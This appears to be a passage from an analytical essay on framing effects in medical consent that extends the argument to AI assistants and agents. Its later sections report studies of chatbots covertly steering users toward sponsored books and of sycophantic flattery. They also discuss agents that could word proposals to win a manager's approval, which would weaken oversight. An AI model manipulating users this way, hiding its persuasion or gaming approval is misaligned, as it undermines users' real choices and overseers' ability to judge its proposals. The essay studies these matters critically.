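| Surgery only under survival wording | 17 | 42 |
| Surgery only under death wording | 0 | 25 |
| **Total whose choice depends on wording** | **17** | **67** |

The upper limit is 67. Anyone who would choose surgery only under the death wording must refuse it under the survival wording, and only 25 in 100 people refused it, so this group is at most 25. The group that moves the usual way must be 17 larger, so it is at most 42, and together the two groups make 67.

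The share of people whose choice depends on the wording can be as high as 67% only if nobody prefers radiation under both wordings and a quarter of people want surgery only after reading how many patients die. Some people may react like that, perhaps because they distrust good news, but a quarter is hard to believe. If nobody does, the share is exactly 17%, and the other 83% choose the same treatment either way. The true share is probably much closer to 17% than to 67%, although the experiment can't show how close.

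Readers can easily mistake other published percentages for the share of people swayed by a wording. In an experiment in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, 184 of 316 people (58.2%) made the choice that their wording encouraged, but about half of the 316 would have done so if everyone had tossed a coin. If the two groups were of equal size, 58.2% corresponds to a gap of about 16 percentage points between the wordings, so at least 16% of choices depended on the wording.

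A sceptic could point to larger effects, such as the 61-point gap among Macchi and Zulato's Italian students. A gap that size means at least 61% of their choices, and possibly almost all, depended on the wording. However, many of the students had misread the death figures.

The sceptic could also point out that survival and death figures are only one part of a presentation. Some of the 83 people who ignore the wording may follow a default or a recommendation. If four features each swayed 17 people in 100, the number swayed by at least one of them could be anywhere from 17, if they were the same people each time, to 68, if they were all different. Nobody can tell where in that range the true number lies without varying all four features among similar people facing the same decision.

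Even when a choice depends on the wording, the person who picks the wording may not control the choice. Suppose the choice really does depend on the wording for 67 patients in 100. A surgeon who uses the same wording for everyone can only move the number who accept surgery between 58 and 75, because any wording that sways some patients towards surgery sways others away from it. If he knew how each patient would react, he could get anywhere from 33 to 100 of them to accept, but few surgeons know their patients that well. A surgeon who has never heard of framing effects may also tip a patient's decision without knowing it.

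### Refusals, questions and second opinions

The professional usually chooses how the options are first described, but the client can respond, most strongly by refusing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the constitutional right to privacy in the United States obliges the government to honour a patient's refusal of care. A patient who dreads an operation can refuse it without giving a reason, however attractively the surgeon describes it.

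A patient's right to refuse treatment protects her less when her doctor wants her to refuse. In the 1982 experiment, 42 in 100 people turned down surgery when its outcomes were described in terms of death, and at least 17 of those 42 would have accepted it if the outcomes had been described in terms of survival. The right to refuse also doesn't help her get a treatment that nobody has mentioned.

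Patients and clients can correct some framing effects by asking questions. A patient who hears that 90 of 100 people survive can ask how many die, and so hear both wordings. She is less likely to ask what "20% fewer deaths" means in absolute numbers, because she would have to notice that the claim leaves something out. A client whose lawyer calls the judge unpredictable may not know what to ask.

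A second opinion may repeat the wording of the first. If every surgeon independently used survival wording 80% of the time, a patient who saw two surgeons would hear the same wording twice in 68% of cases, and might take that as confirmation. She would probably learn more from a specialist in another treatment, who has different habits and preferences. But second opinions take time and often money, which a defendant whose plea offer expires on Friday may not have.

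The professional chooses how the options are first presented, and how much he controls after that depends on the client. A well-informed client with time can get the options described in several ways, but one who is frightened, hurried or poor will often have to rely on the first description she hears.

### Whether any presentation is neutral

In the commentary *Should we nudge informed consent?*, Brooks (2013) argues that people always choose in some context, so the question is how best to nudge them, not whether to. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any options or changing their costs much. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a similar argument by supporters of nudging in public policy. They say that options are always framed in some way, so someone has to decide how to frame them, and there is no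 real alternative to paternalism.

Chwang (2016), in *Consent's Been Framed*, doubts that giving both the survival and the death figures, the obvious candidate for a neutral presentation, is really neutral. Hearing the word "survival" may make a pessimistic patient more hopeful than she would want to be. Or she may concentrate on whichever figure comes first, so "90% survival, 10% mortality" and "10% mortality, 90% survival" could lead to opposite choices. Yeo (2024), in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, replies that there is evidence against such order effects. Experimental results conflict on whether people given both figures respond more like those given only the survival figure or those given only the death figure, so Chwang's worry about the word "survival" may still be right for some patients.

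A pie chart avoids loaded words, and Chwang cites research suggesting that such charts can eliminate framing effects. But he points out that if the chart shows survivors in blue and deaths in red, a patient whose eye is drawn to red may refuse an operation she would accept with the colours reversed. He also mentions a worry, which he traces to Kirklin's *Framing, truth telling and the problem with non-directive counselling* (2007), that even giving a prognosis presupposes that life is better than death.

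These examples make it plausible that no presentation is perfectly neutral, but they don't show that all presentations steer people equally, or that the surgeon must choose which one to use. A hospital could require its surgeons to give both figures, always in the same order. The order might favour surgery slightly, but no surgeon could vary it from patient to patient. *The Meta-Nudge* also argues that many supposedly unavoidable nudges can be avoided.

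The sceptic's argument therefore doesn't show that professionals generally make their clients' decisions. Most of the 1982 respondents would probably have chosen the same treatment under either wording. The argument is most convincing when the client has no settled view, can't get another description of the options, and faces a professional who knows how the client will react.

### Consent that would reverse

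Of every 75 people who accept surgery when its outcomes are described in terms of survival, at least 17 would have refused if the same outcomes had been described in terms of death, and the surgeon can't tell which ones they are. Even if these patients signed a consent form, it is not obvious that they gave valid consent, meaning agreement that actually gives the surgeon permission to operate.

Hanna (2011), in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects*, argues that such a patient's consent is irrelevant to whether the surgeon may proceed. She agreed to the operation when told that 90 of 100 people survive it, so she seems to have waived her right not to be operated on. But she would have refused if told that 10 of 100 die, so she also seems to have kept that right. Both descriptions mention something morally relevant, and Hanna finds it hard to believe that the surgeon's right to operate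 could depend on which one he used. He concludes that if framing undermines consent, there may be good reason to doubt that consent waives rights in the way people usually think.

One difficulty is what the surgeon should do next. If the patient's agreement to surgery doesn't count because she would have chosen radiation under the other wording, then her agreement to radiation wouldn't count either. If neither counts, she is left with no treatment, which she doesn't want under either wording. Hanna could say that the patient's welfare should then decide which treatment she gets. But it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that a patient can give valid consent to a treatment she might not have chosen under the other wording.

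In *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, Gelinas (2015) accepts for the sake of argument that consent waives rights, but denies that being prone to reverse one's choice is enough to invalidate consent. He distinguishes between describing a treatment adequately and getting the patient to understand it. A patient may understand a poorly described treatment because they already know the facts the doctor left out, or misunderstand a treatment that was described well. If describing an operation in terms of deaths regularly caused misunderstandings, that description might be inadequate, but the problem would then be the misunderstanding.

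If one of the Italian students added up the cumulative deaths and chose radiation, he was badly informed, and his choice was defective even if he would have made the same one under survival wording. Conversely, a patient may understand both wordings perfectly and still lean towards surgery after one and radiation after the other.

Hanna replies that looking only at how much information people have ignores other things that affect their choices. His best case is the patient who understands everything and still reverses her choice when the framing changes, since more information wouldn't help her. Gelinas has to accept her consent whichever treatment she chooses. That is easier if she has no complete ranking of the two treatments, because then neither choice goes against her values. It is harder if she is dismayed to discover that she would have answered differently.

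### Framing as a kind of ignorance

Chwang agrees with Hanna that framing effects can invalidate consent to medical treatment, but thinks that doctors can solve the problem. He compares framing with ignorance. Someone can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are badly injured, or because the shop said that 90% of riders were satisfied rather than that 10% were dissatisfied. Medicine has stricter standards because the stakes are usually higher and patients can't reasonably be expected to find and evaluate medical information themselves. Inconsistent reasoning makes a patient less autonomous, just as ignorance does, so Chwang thinks that doctors who must inform patients must also deal with framing effects.

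Both of Chwang's reasons seem to apply to criminal defence lawyers too. A defendant deciding whether to plead guilty has a great deal at stake and usually can't judge the evidence as well as her lawyer can. If he is right about surgeons, lawyers should probably also check whether a client would accept the same plea if it were described differently.

Chwang proposes that the remedy for framing effects, as for ignorance, is to remove them. On his account, the actual patient must agree to surgery, and her answer must be the same under any other equivalent wording. She is then not subject to the framing effect. It is not enough that she would have agreed if she had been immune to framing, because nobody can find out what she would have said in that case.

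A doctor could explain to patients that 90% survival is the same as 10% mortality and that people tend to react differently to the two. The doctor could also ask them to write down the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment and the information that mattered most to their choice. Chwang cites one experiment in which a questionnaire of this kind eliminated the framing effect, and another in which telling people to "think like a scientist" reduced it.

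Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, is extremely doubtful that this will work. He cites the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who finds little evidence that teaching people about their biases gets rid of them and notes that small details can trigger many biases. Chwang has a fair answer to the second point. Doctors can't remove all of a patient's ignorance either, so they explain what matters most and leave out the chemistry. They could likewise address the most important framing effects and ignore the rest.

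Chwang's answer is less satisfying for patients who remain susceptible to framing after a full explanation. He leaves open what their consent is worth, since that depends on the purpose of consent. An honest attempt to explain may be enough if the purpose is to give people a reasonable chance to opt out. But if the purpose is to obtain fully rational decisions, these patients are incompetent and their consent has no force. This second view would be drastic, because the physicians in the 1982 experiment also reacted to the wording, and few people would call them incompetent to choose their own treatment.

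Checking whether the explanation has worked is also difficult. Asking the patient again in other words doesn't show what she would have said if she had heard those words first, because she may stick to her earlier answer. Experiments can show that a questionnaire reduces framing effects in a group, but they can't confirm that a particular patient's choice was unaffected by framing.

### Trivial influences on ordinary choices

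Director thinks that no cure is needed. He takes Hanna to rely on the principle that consent is invalid if it depends on an arbitrary influence, and he thinks everyday life is full of counterexamples. A salesman truthfully tells a customer that 90% of his couches last more than five years, because he knows she would be less likely to buy one if he said that 10% don't. Her purchase is still valid. If a diner orders the salad special but would have ordered the steak special had the waiter mentioned that instead, the waiter should still bring the salad. Competent adults are often inconsistent, but Director thinks this doesn't entitle anyone to disregard their decisions.

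The restaurant example is weaker than it looks, because the waiter left out an option instead of describing the same menu in an equivalent way. A surgeon who mentioned an operation but not a reasonable alternative would have breached his duty under British law, and hardly anyone would excuse him on the grounds that waiters do the same. The couch is a better comparison, but Chwang can accept it because he thinks the standards for shopping are lower.

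Director replies that nothing special about medicine makes framing undermine consent. Buying a house is also a high-stakes decision, and people who sell cars or arrange loans also know far more than their customers. Doctors do have duties that salesmen lack, including duties to inform and benefit their patients. But describing an operation by its survival rate withholds no information, and a doctor who steers a patient into a bad operation wrongs her by harming her, not by acting without her consent.

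This defence assumes that patients get the same information from either wording, and Yeo argues that many don't. He relies on experiments by the psychologist David Mandel using the disease problem. When a description gave only one side of an outcome, such as "400 people will die", 64% of 147 participants said they understood the number as "at least 400" and 30% as exactly 400. If patients read survival rates the same way, "10 of 100 die" suggests that more than 10 might die, and "90 of 100 survive" suggests that more than 90 might survive.

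If patients take a stated number to mean "at least" that number, how much it misleads them depends on which higher numbers they imagine. In the most extreme case Yeo considers, a patient treats every number from the stated one upwards as equally likely. She would then expect an average of 55 deaths per 100 operations if told that 10 patients die, and 5 if told that 90 survive, when the true number is 10. Most patients presumably stay much closer to the stated figure, but nobody has measured this.

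The evidence is disputed. Yeo acknowledges that several researchers failed to replicate the finding that framing effects depend on the "at least" reading, and that participants may have reported this reading to make their earlier choices look sensible. Al (2024), in *Is framing of treatment options misleading?*, questions whether the research applies to treatment decisions at all. Yeo answers that a reasonable suspicion is enough when the remedy is so easy. A doctor can say "exactly 10" or give both figures. That is a good reason to change the wording, but it does not show that doctors who use survival wording mislead their patients.

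Some of the disagreement about consent arises because people expect it to serve several functions. *Reframing Consent for Clinical Research* distinguishes seven, including giving participants control, fitting the decision to their values and protecting their welfare. A patient who accepted surgery because of the wording still authorised it and could have stopped it, but her acceptance is weaker evidence that surgery fits her values. Director is therefore probably right that the surgeon has her permission, if she understood the figures. Chwang is also right that the surgeon should do more to find out what she wants, especially when this takes only another sentence or a short questionnaire.

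### Doctors who choose the wording on purpose

A surgeon who knows about framing effects could use them to get patients to accept the treatment he thinks best. Cohen (2013), in *Nudging and Informed Consent*, defends this kind of nudging. He concedes that it can improperly exploit people's cognitive weaknesses, but thinks it is legitimate in many other conditions and could help doctors benefit patients while respecting their autonomy.

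Chwang sets out several of Cohen's arguments. One is that some nudges help people think, such as a deadline that stops a patient from putting off a decision. Another is that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, and a doctor who gives an accurate success rate neither coerces nor deceives. A third is that a patient who accepts surgery after hearing the survival rate actually prefers it, while the refusal she would have given after hearing the death rate is only hypothetical.

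Chwang answers that the last argument would also justify operating on a patient who had never heard about the risks, since her uninformed agreement is just as actual. Consent can also be invalid without coercion or deception, as when someone takes advantage of a drunk person's agreeable mood. Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*, likewise criticised Cohen for leaving key premises undefended.

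Simkulet (2017), in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, assumes that informed consent requires doctors to tell the truth and argues that they can't do this while nudging. His title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true and who misrepresents what he is doing. A surgeon who mentions survivors just to get a signature may say something true, but he seems to be informing the patient when he is trying to influence her decision.

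Simkulet thinks that framing and recommendations can both be rational persuasion if they help the patient understand her options, and that doctors may need them to inform her properly. According to Yeo, Simkulet holds that each treatment warrants a certain level of fear or hope, and that wording is misleading if it reliably produces the wrong level. Cohen objected that this sets too high a standard for understanding, because the patient still receives accurate figures.

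Simkulet's idea has some merit, because a patient who can repeat that 10 of 100 people die, but feels no concern about it, may not have taken it in. But in a preference-sensitive decision, part of what the patient has to decide is how much to fear an early death compared with years of breathlessness. If a surgeon adjusts his wording until she is as frightened as he thinks she should be, he has made part of that decision for her.

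In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, Gelfand (2023) disputes the assumption that any untruth invalidates consent. He imagines a doctor telling a patient who doesn't grasp how serious his cancer is that chemotherapy would probably give him only three months of life, with severe nausea and extreme pain. Once he is paying attention, she admits she exaggerated and says it would give him six to eight months, with periods when he felt normal. He then chooses chemotherapy. Gelfand thinks the patient's consent is valid. That seems right, but only because the doctor corrected the figures before he decided, whereas a surgeon who uses survival wording to get agreement doesn't usually go on to mention the deaths.

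A doctor can also inform and nudge a patient at the same time. *At odds with the truth*, Simkulet's later reply to his critics, discusses a doctor who gives a patient accurate information about a vaccine and adds that most people the patient's age get it. The remark may be true and useful to the patient, but the doctor also makes it because people tend to do what others do.

Ploug and Holm, in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, argue that three positions on nudging and consent all fail to protect patients' autonomy in the clinic. They suggest that nudging and informed consent are each valuable, but in different domains. On this view, a health service might send everyone over 65 an appointment for a flu vaccine, while a surgeon discussing a heart valve should avoid nudging. The boundary is not always clear, since someone who turns up for the appointment still has to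 consent to the injection.

*Habits, Nudges, and Consent* (2013) separates nudges by how they work. Soft nudges can be compatible with informed consent. Hard nudges work through less conscious processes, such as habits, and are more effective but harder to reconcile with consent. Survival wording looks like a hard nudge when the patient doesn't notice it, whereas she would almost certainly notice a deadline.

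### Whether intention matters

Two surgeons might each tell a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation. One has always put it that way without thinking about it, while the other has read about framing effects and wants the patient to accept. The patient hears the same words and reacts the same way in both cases, so it is hard to see how her consent could be valid in one and invalid in the other.

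Director argues that the second surgeon may be doing what he should. If every wording pushes the patient in some direction, he should choose one that pushes her towards what is good for her. Director considers an objection adapted from the philosopher Robert Noggle. A man on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. Director replies that this shows only that people shouldn't nudge others into harm.

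His reply works only if the surgeon knows what is good for the patient. Director defines this as the option that best achieves what she wants, and assumes that the doctor acts in good faith and considers her wishes. The urologists in Scherr's recordings seldom asked their patients how important sex was to them. A doctor who doesn't ask may frame the options in a sincere attempt to help the patient and still steer him towards the wrong treatment.

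Intention also matters because it affects how the surgeons would speak to other patients. The first would use the same words with someone he thought should refuse the operation, but the second would switch to describing the risk of death. Although the first surgeon's wording still influences patients, it doesn't depend on what he wants them to choose. The second can use wording to get his way whenever a patient is open to persuasion, so the sceptic's conclusion that the professional decides fits him much better, even if both surgeons have the same effect on this patient.

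Patients may care about the difference too. Director cites interviews with 21 people who generally approved of nudges towards healthier behaviour if they were well intended. But some said they wouldn't like to find out that they had been led to a decision without knowing it. Director concludes that doctors needn't disclose framing unless better evidence shows that finding out would damage trust. With so few interviews, avoiding covert framing would be safer until there is better evidence that patients don't mind.

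Sometimes deliberate framing benefits the patient directly. People who expect a side effect are more likely to experience it (the nocebo effect), so a doctor may have a good reason to say that most patients don't get headaches. This might make patients underestimate the risk, but Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Can Positive Framing Reduce Nocebo Side Effects?*, found only one study of nocebo effects that had tested whether it does. In that study, patients overestimated the risk under both wordings, and those who read the positive one came closer to the true figure.

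Yeo would allow a misleading frame in treatment decisions only if it were needed to prevent great harm or greatly enhance the patient's autonomy, if it were reasonably effective, and if no honest method would work as well. Few cases are likely to meet these conditions, because a surgeon who thinks a patient should have an operation can nearly always recommend it openly and explain why. The patient can then ask whether those reasons apply to her.

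## AI systems that present options to people

People now ask AI assistants many of the questions they would ask a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser. A patient with a failing heart valve can ask a chatbot what her options are, which one looks best and why. An assistant meant to do what its user wants leaves the decision to her, but it also writes the list of options she chooses from.

A chatbot's reply can frame a choice through wording, emphasis, order, defaults and recommendations, sometimes all in a single sentence. If a traveller asks an assistant to find a hotel, it might answer, "I've found three, and I'll book the first unless you'd prefer another." That reply leaves out every other hotel in the city, puts one at the top, makes it the default and implies that it is the best. The traveller can still turn it down, and the assistant will not book it.

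### How an assistant differs from a doctor

A patient misled by a doctor knows whom to complain about, because the doctor must be licensed and owes each patient a duty of care. A chatbot has no licence and no personal duty to anyone, although the company that runs it may have legal duties to its customers. The company may also have its own interests, such as selling advertisements, and can write them into instructions that the user never sees.

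One model also advises far more people than any doctor. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that ChatGPT had reached 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Surgeons have different habits, so their patients hear a mixture of wordings, and some of the effects cancel out. If a popular model habitually lists surgery before tablets, everyone who asks it gets that order. An order that changes only 1 decision in 100 would change 10,000 in a million. Asking the same model for a second opinion would not help much.

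A chatbot's words are easier to check than a surgeon's. What a surgeon says in a consultation usually goes unrecorded, but a company can store every reply its model gives. Researchers can also put the same question to a model thousands of times and change one phrase, which works like an audit visit and costs very little. However, a company could run the same tests to find out which wording sells most.

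### Chatbots instructed to sell a book

Two shopping experiments from early 2026 tested how far a chatbot can steer people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others told a chatbot what they liked to read, and it searched the catalogue and suggested books. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were similar across models.

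| How participants saw the books | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

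The last column shows the participants' average score. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and the others scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored.

Neither listing sponsored books first nor replacing the search page with a chatbot raised the share of people choosing one much above the roughly 20% expected from random choice. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added 34 percentage points, so at least 34 in every 100 people chose a sponsored book who would have chosen a non-sponsored one with the neutral chatbot. Because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, readers could not learn from the chatbot's enthusiasm which book would suit them.

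This effect looks much larger than the effect of the filmed doctors who mildly praised one treatment. The chatbots could tailor their arguments to what each reader had told them, whereas the doctors said the same thing to everyone. Choosing a disappointing novel also does less harm than choosing the wrong treatment.

In the transcripts, chatbots instructed to persuade wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and used superlatives and emotional language almost exclusively for sponsored books. They also added warnings to their descriptions of other books, or described them flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives in these ways. This is only a correlation, since the chatbots may have done this more with readers who were already easy to persuade. The chatbots rarely invented facts, so a rule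 that banned only false statements would have allowed nearly all of this selective emphasis.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The warning and labels may have had no effect, or they may have reduced the share by as much as 12 points, which would still leave most of the persuasive effect. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers tested the labels in a second experiment, about two weeks after the first, with new participants.

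Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but didn't take them into account when judging the chatbot's recommendations. A label identifies the sponsored book but doesn't show that the chatbot is describing the other four less favourably than it otherwise would. Some chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. Like a client who learns about her adviser's commission, the reader still has to work out how much to discount the advice.

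Hiding the intention to persuade made the chatbots less effective, but it also made readers less likely to notice bias. In that version, 14.6% of readers reported any bias, compared with 22.3% when the chatbot persuaded openly and without labels. A company worried about its reputation might accept lower sales to reduce the risk of detection.

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no clear difference between the versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. Another explanation is that few participants cared much which book they got, since most took the $1 even though the average price in the catalogue was $7.40.

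The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the three persuasion versions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it before. Those who still kept it could not exchange it for a different book, so keeping it doesn't show that they would have chosen it without the sales talk. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can steer people who have weak preferences, but it can't show how well the same methods would work on a patient who dreads an operation.

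### Chatbots that support a user's first idea

A chatbot without a sponsor can also be selective. Many models are sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and support whatever the users already seem to favour. Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether this changes what people decide. Each of their 1,510 American participants faced ten of 30 tasks, such as dividing money between savings and shares or deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

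Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% expected the chats to push people further towards their initial leaning.

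The chats had the opposite effect on average. The choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together after a chat with the ordinary chatbot than among people who decided alone. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's information outweighed its flattery. This is plausible, because someone who leans towards keeping her $3 has probably thought of the reasons to keep it, but an argument for sending some may be new to her.

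People who used the more sycophantic chatbot stayed closer to their first leanings than those who used the ordinary one, though they did not become detectably more extreme than people who decided alone. They also found the sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the standard opening messages to 54 other models and found the ordinary chatbot about as sycophantic as the average model, so the main result probably doesn't depend on using an unusually restrained chatbot.

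The book experiment and this one both involved selective emphasis, but only the book experiment moved people toward what was emphasized. A sponsor's chatbot gives readers reasons to want something they had not been considering, while a sycophantic one mostly repeats reasons they already had. That would make a hidden sponsor more dangerous than flattery. But the tasks also differed, and four minutes of flattery may not have the same effect as months of it.

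It is also unclear whether the people who changed their minds about matters of taste or morality were better off. They felt more confident in their decisions, but people who follow bad advice might feel more confident too. A few models could also make everyone's choices more alike than their values justify.

### The same odds, different advice

The way users describe their options can also change the advice they get. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 invented scenarios in which someone considers a risky step, such as starting a treatment, making an investment or pursuing a legal claim. The chance of success was 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. In one version the user mentioned, for example, a 60% chance of a good outcome, and in another a 40% chance of not achieving it. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

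The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases (2,153 of 6,644). Almost all of these changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In 1,301 cases, the answer was "uncertain" under the gain wording and "no" under the loss wording. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". In these two groups, which make up 92% of the changes, mentioning failure made the advice more cautious.

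GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, changed its answer when the wording changed in 63% of cases, which raises the average. The other six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 22% to 33% of cases. Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller test with three of the models, answers differed about 7% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 34% of the time when it changed.

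A shift from "yes" to "uncertain" matters to a user who wanted to know whether to go ahead. The models can't be right to recommend an investment under one wording and withhold a recommendation under the other, unless the wording itself carries relevant information. A user who mentions failure may be more afraid of it, and a good adviser would take that into account. But it would be better to ask her than to infer this from her wording. Most of the scenarios included little about what the person valued, so "uncertain" may often have been the best answer under both wordings.

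If a surgeon tells a patient that an operation fails 40% of the time and she types that into a chatbot, the chatbot's advice is likely to be more cautious than if he had told her that the operation succeeds 60% of the time. She may then treat that advice as a second opinion that confirms her doubts, although the surgeon's wording influenced both the advice and the doubts.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the effect by restating the odds in a standard form that gave the chances of both success and failure. In the smaller test, which used 32 scenarios in conversational language, this cut the share of answers that changed from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as when a model answers the same question twice. Instructing the models to look past the wording lowered the share only to 22.8%.

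The remedy is the same as NICE's advice to doctors, which has had mixed results with patients. It probably works better with models because software can restate the odds before the model answers, which leaves little difference between the two versions. Nobody can do that for a patient who has already heard the surgeon describe the odds. Even if a model gives the same advice for both versions, that advice may still be bad.

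### Agents that choose from a seller's list

An AI agent can browse websites, book rooms or buy things for its user. To do so, it has to choose from a list written by someone else, often a seller. If the order of that list affects the agent's choice, it affects the user too, even though she never sees the list.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested agents based on 17 models in a simulated online shop. Each agent viewed two similar products and put one in the basket. With ordinary pairs, viewing order clearly affected only four models. When the researchers gave both products the same rating and price, it affected 13, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. The exception, GPT-4.1 Nano, nearly always chose the first.

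For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect with matched products was 47 points, so the agent would choose the second product about 74% of the time. This hardly matters to a single shopper, because the two products have the same price and rating. But it matters to sellers, and it could eventually harm shoppers if sellers competed for the best position instead of lowering their prices.

Thirty people who chose between the ordinary pairs showed an order effect of 4 points, but with so few people this figure is imprecise and the effect could be due to chance. They also did not see the matched pairs, where the models' order effects were most common. So the experiment doesn't establish how much more sensitive to order the agents are than people.

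The agents also responded to sales messages, such as one that called a product a best seller. This effect nearly disappeared when the agent's instructions said that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. An agent that knows what its user cares about should therefore be harder for a seller to steer. But the agents followed such instructions too closely and largely ignored features the user hadn't mentioned. A shopper who says only that she is on a tight budget might get something cheap and badly reviewed.

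Small models can be especially unreliable. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of hotel rooms for a user who relied on them for all decisions. Several smaller models consistently picked the first room, whatever its features. Larger models weighed the features but generally put a higher price on extras than human guests had in an earlier study, so an agent using such a model might spend more than its user would.

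Defaults also influence models. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), people and models chose among baskets of hidden prizes and could pay to see some of the contents first. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time when the game did not offer it as the default, and 88% when it did. GPT-4o and two other models chose it close to 100% of the time when it was the default. The default was the basket with the most prizes, and the models that always accepted it earned at least as much as people did, so accepting it was not necessarily a mistake.

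Random suggestions are a better test of whether the models were too compliant. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people chose it 37% of the time and the models chose it 62% to 99% of the time. Following the suggestion was sometimes reasonable because it revealed one of the basket's better features for free, but people had the same information and followed it much less often.

These were older models. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports that some newer models, which reason at length before they act, can come closer to humans in how sensitive they are to nudges, though not reliably. They are also expensive to run. The researchers estimate that robust agents could cost 30 to 100 times as much as standard ones, according to *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026). If so, many users will presumably have the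 cheaper, more easily influenced kind.

The strength of a default also depends on the sentence that introduces it. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) had seven models play a game in which four players take tokens from a shared pool. The instructions included a pre-filled number. One such number, 26, had no strategic justification.

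GPT-5.4 gave the number 26 a probability of 27% when the instructions called it pre-selected and said the player could change it. The probability rose to 88% when the instructions called it pre-filled and said the player could keep it or choose another, which means practically the same thing. Telling the models to select whatever number they preferred weakened the default's effect on average, but one model still chose 26 almost every time.

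The models in this game were playing for themselves, and the researchers had turned off the GPT models' step-by-step reasoning, so the exact figures may be a poor guide to how an agent would buy insurance for a customer. But an insurer that wrote its own web forms could try several versions of such a sentence and keep the one that led the most agents to accept its preferred policy. The customer would see only that her agent had recommended it.

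### Whether obeying the user is enough

Every reader in the book experiment made the final choice, and the chatbots did not override it. If an assistant only has to carry out what the user decides, the chatbot that led 61% of readers to a sponsored book did its job as well as the neutral one.

A user's decision is good evidence of what she wants only if the assistant didn't cause it. If a sponsor's chatbot talks a user into buying a thriller and then orders it for her, it has followed both her instruction and the sponsor's. In economists' terms, she has formal authority (the right to decide), but the sponsor has much of the real authority (effective control over the decision). The sceptical argument that a client's right to decide is hollow applies most clearly here, because the sponsor who wrote the chatbot's instructions wanted a particular outcome and the user didn't know it.

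The problem gets worse as the options become harder to check. A reader can look up a book's reviews, but a manager whose AI agent proposes three ways to replace the company's payroll software may never learn that there was a fourth. When she has to decide whether to let the agent continue, she may be more inclined to approve if it reports that its next step will succeed in 98 cases out of 100 than if it reports that the step will fail in 2. The agent's wording therefore affects whether she tells it to stop, even though it would stop if she did.

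The rate at which users approve an AI agent's proposals doesn't show whether the user or the agent is in practice making the decisions. If a manager approves 95% of the proposals, they may suit her needs very well, or she may have stopped reading them. The agent may also describe its proposals in whatever way is most likely to win approval.

Training could encourage AI systems to frame options persuasively. If a developer rewards a model whenever users accept its proposals, a persuasive description of a mediocre proposal earns the same reward as a plain description of a good one. The developer would learn more by giving similar users differently worded but equivalent descriptions of the same proposal and comparing approval rates. It could also include an occasional proposal that a careful reader would reject, and see how many users notice.

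The main reply is that an assistant cannot give advice without influencing people. An assistant that searches 5,495 books has to leave out nearly all of them and show the rest in some order. Cherep, quoted by Dolan, makes a similar point about the websites and menus that agents deal with, where "nudges will always exist". People also ask for advice because they want it to influence them, so an assistant that never affected anyone's decision would be useless.

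This reply is right that an assistant can't avoid all influence, but that doesn't show that obedience is enough. The neutral chatbot in the book experiment also had to put some books first, and 27% of its readers chose a sponsored one. Its inability to get this figure down to exactly 20% doesn't justify another chatbot raising it to 61%.

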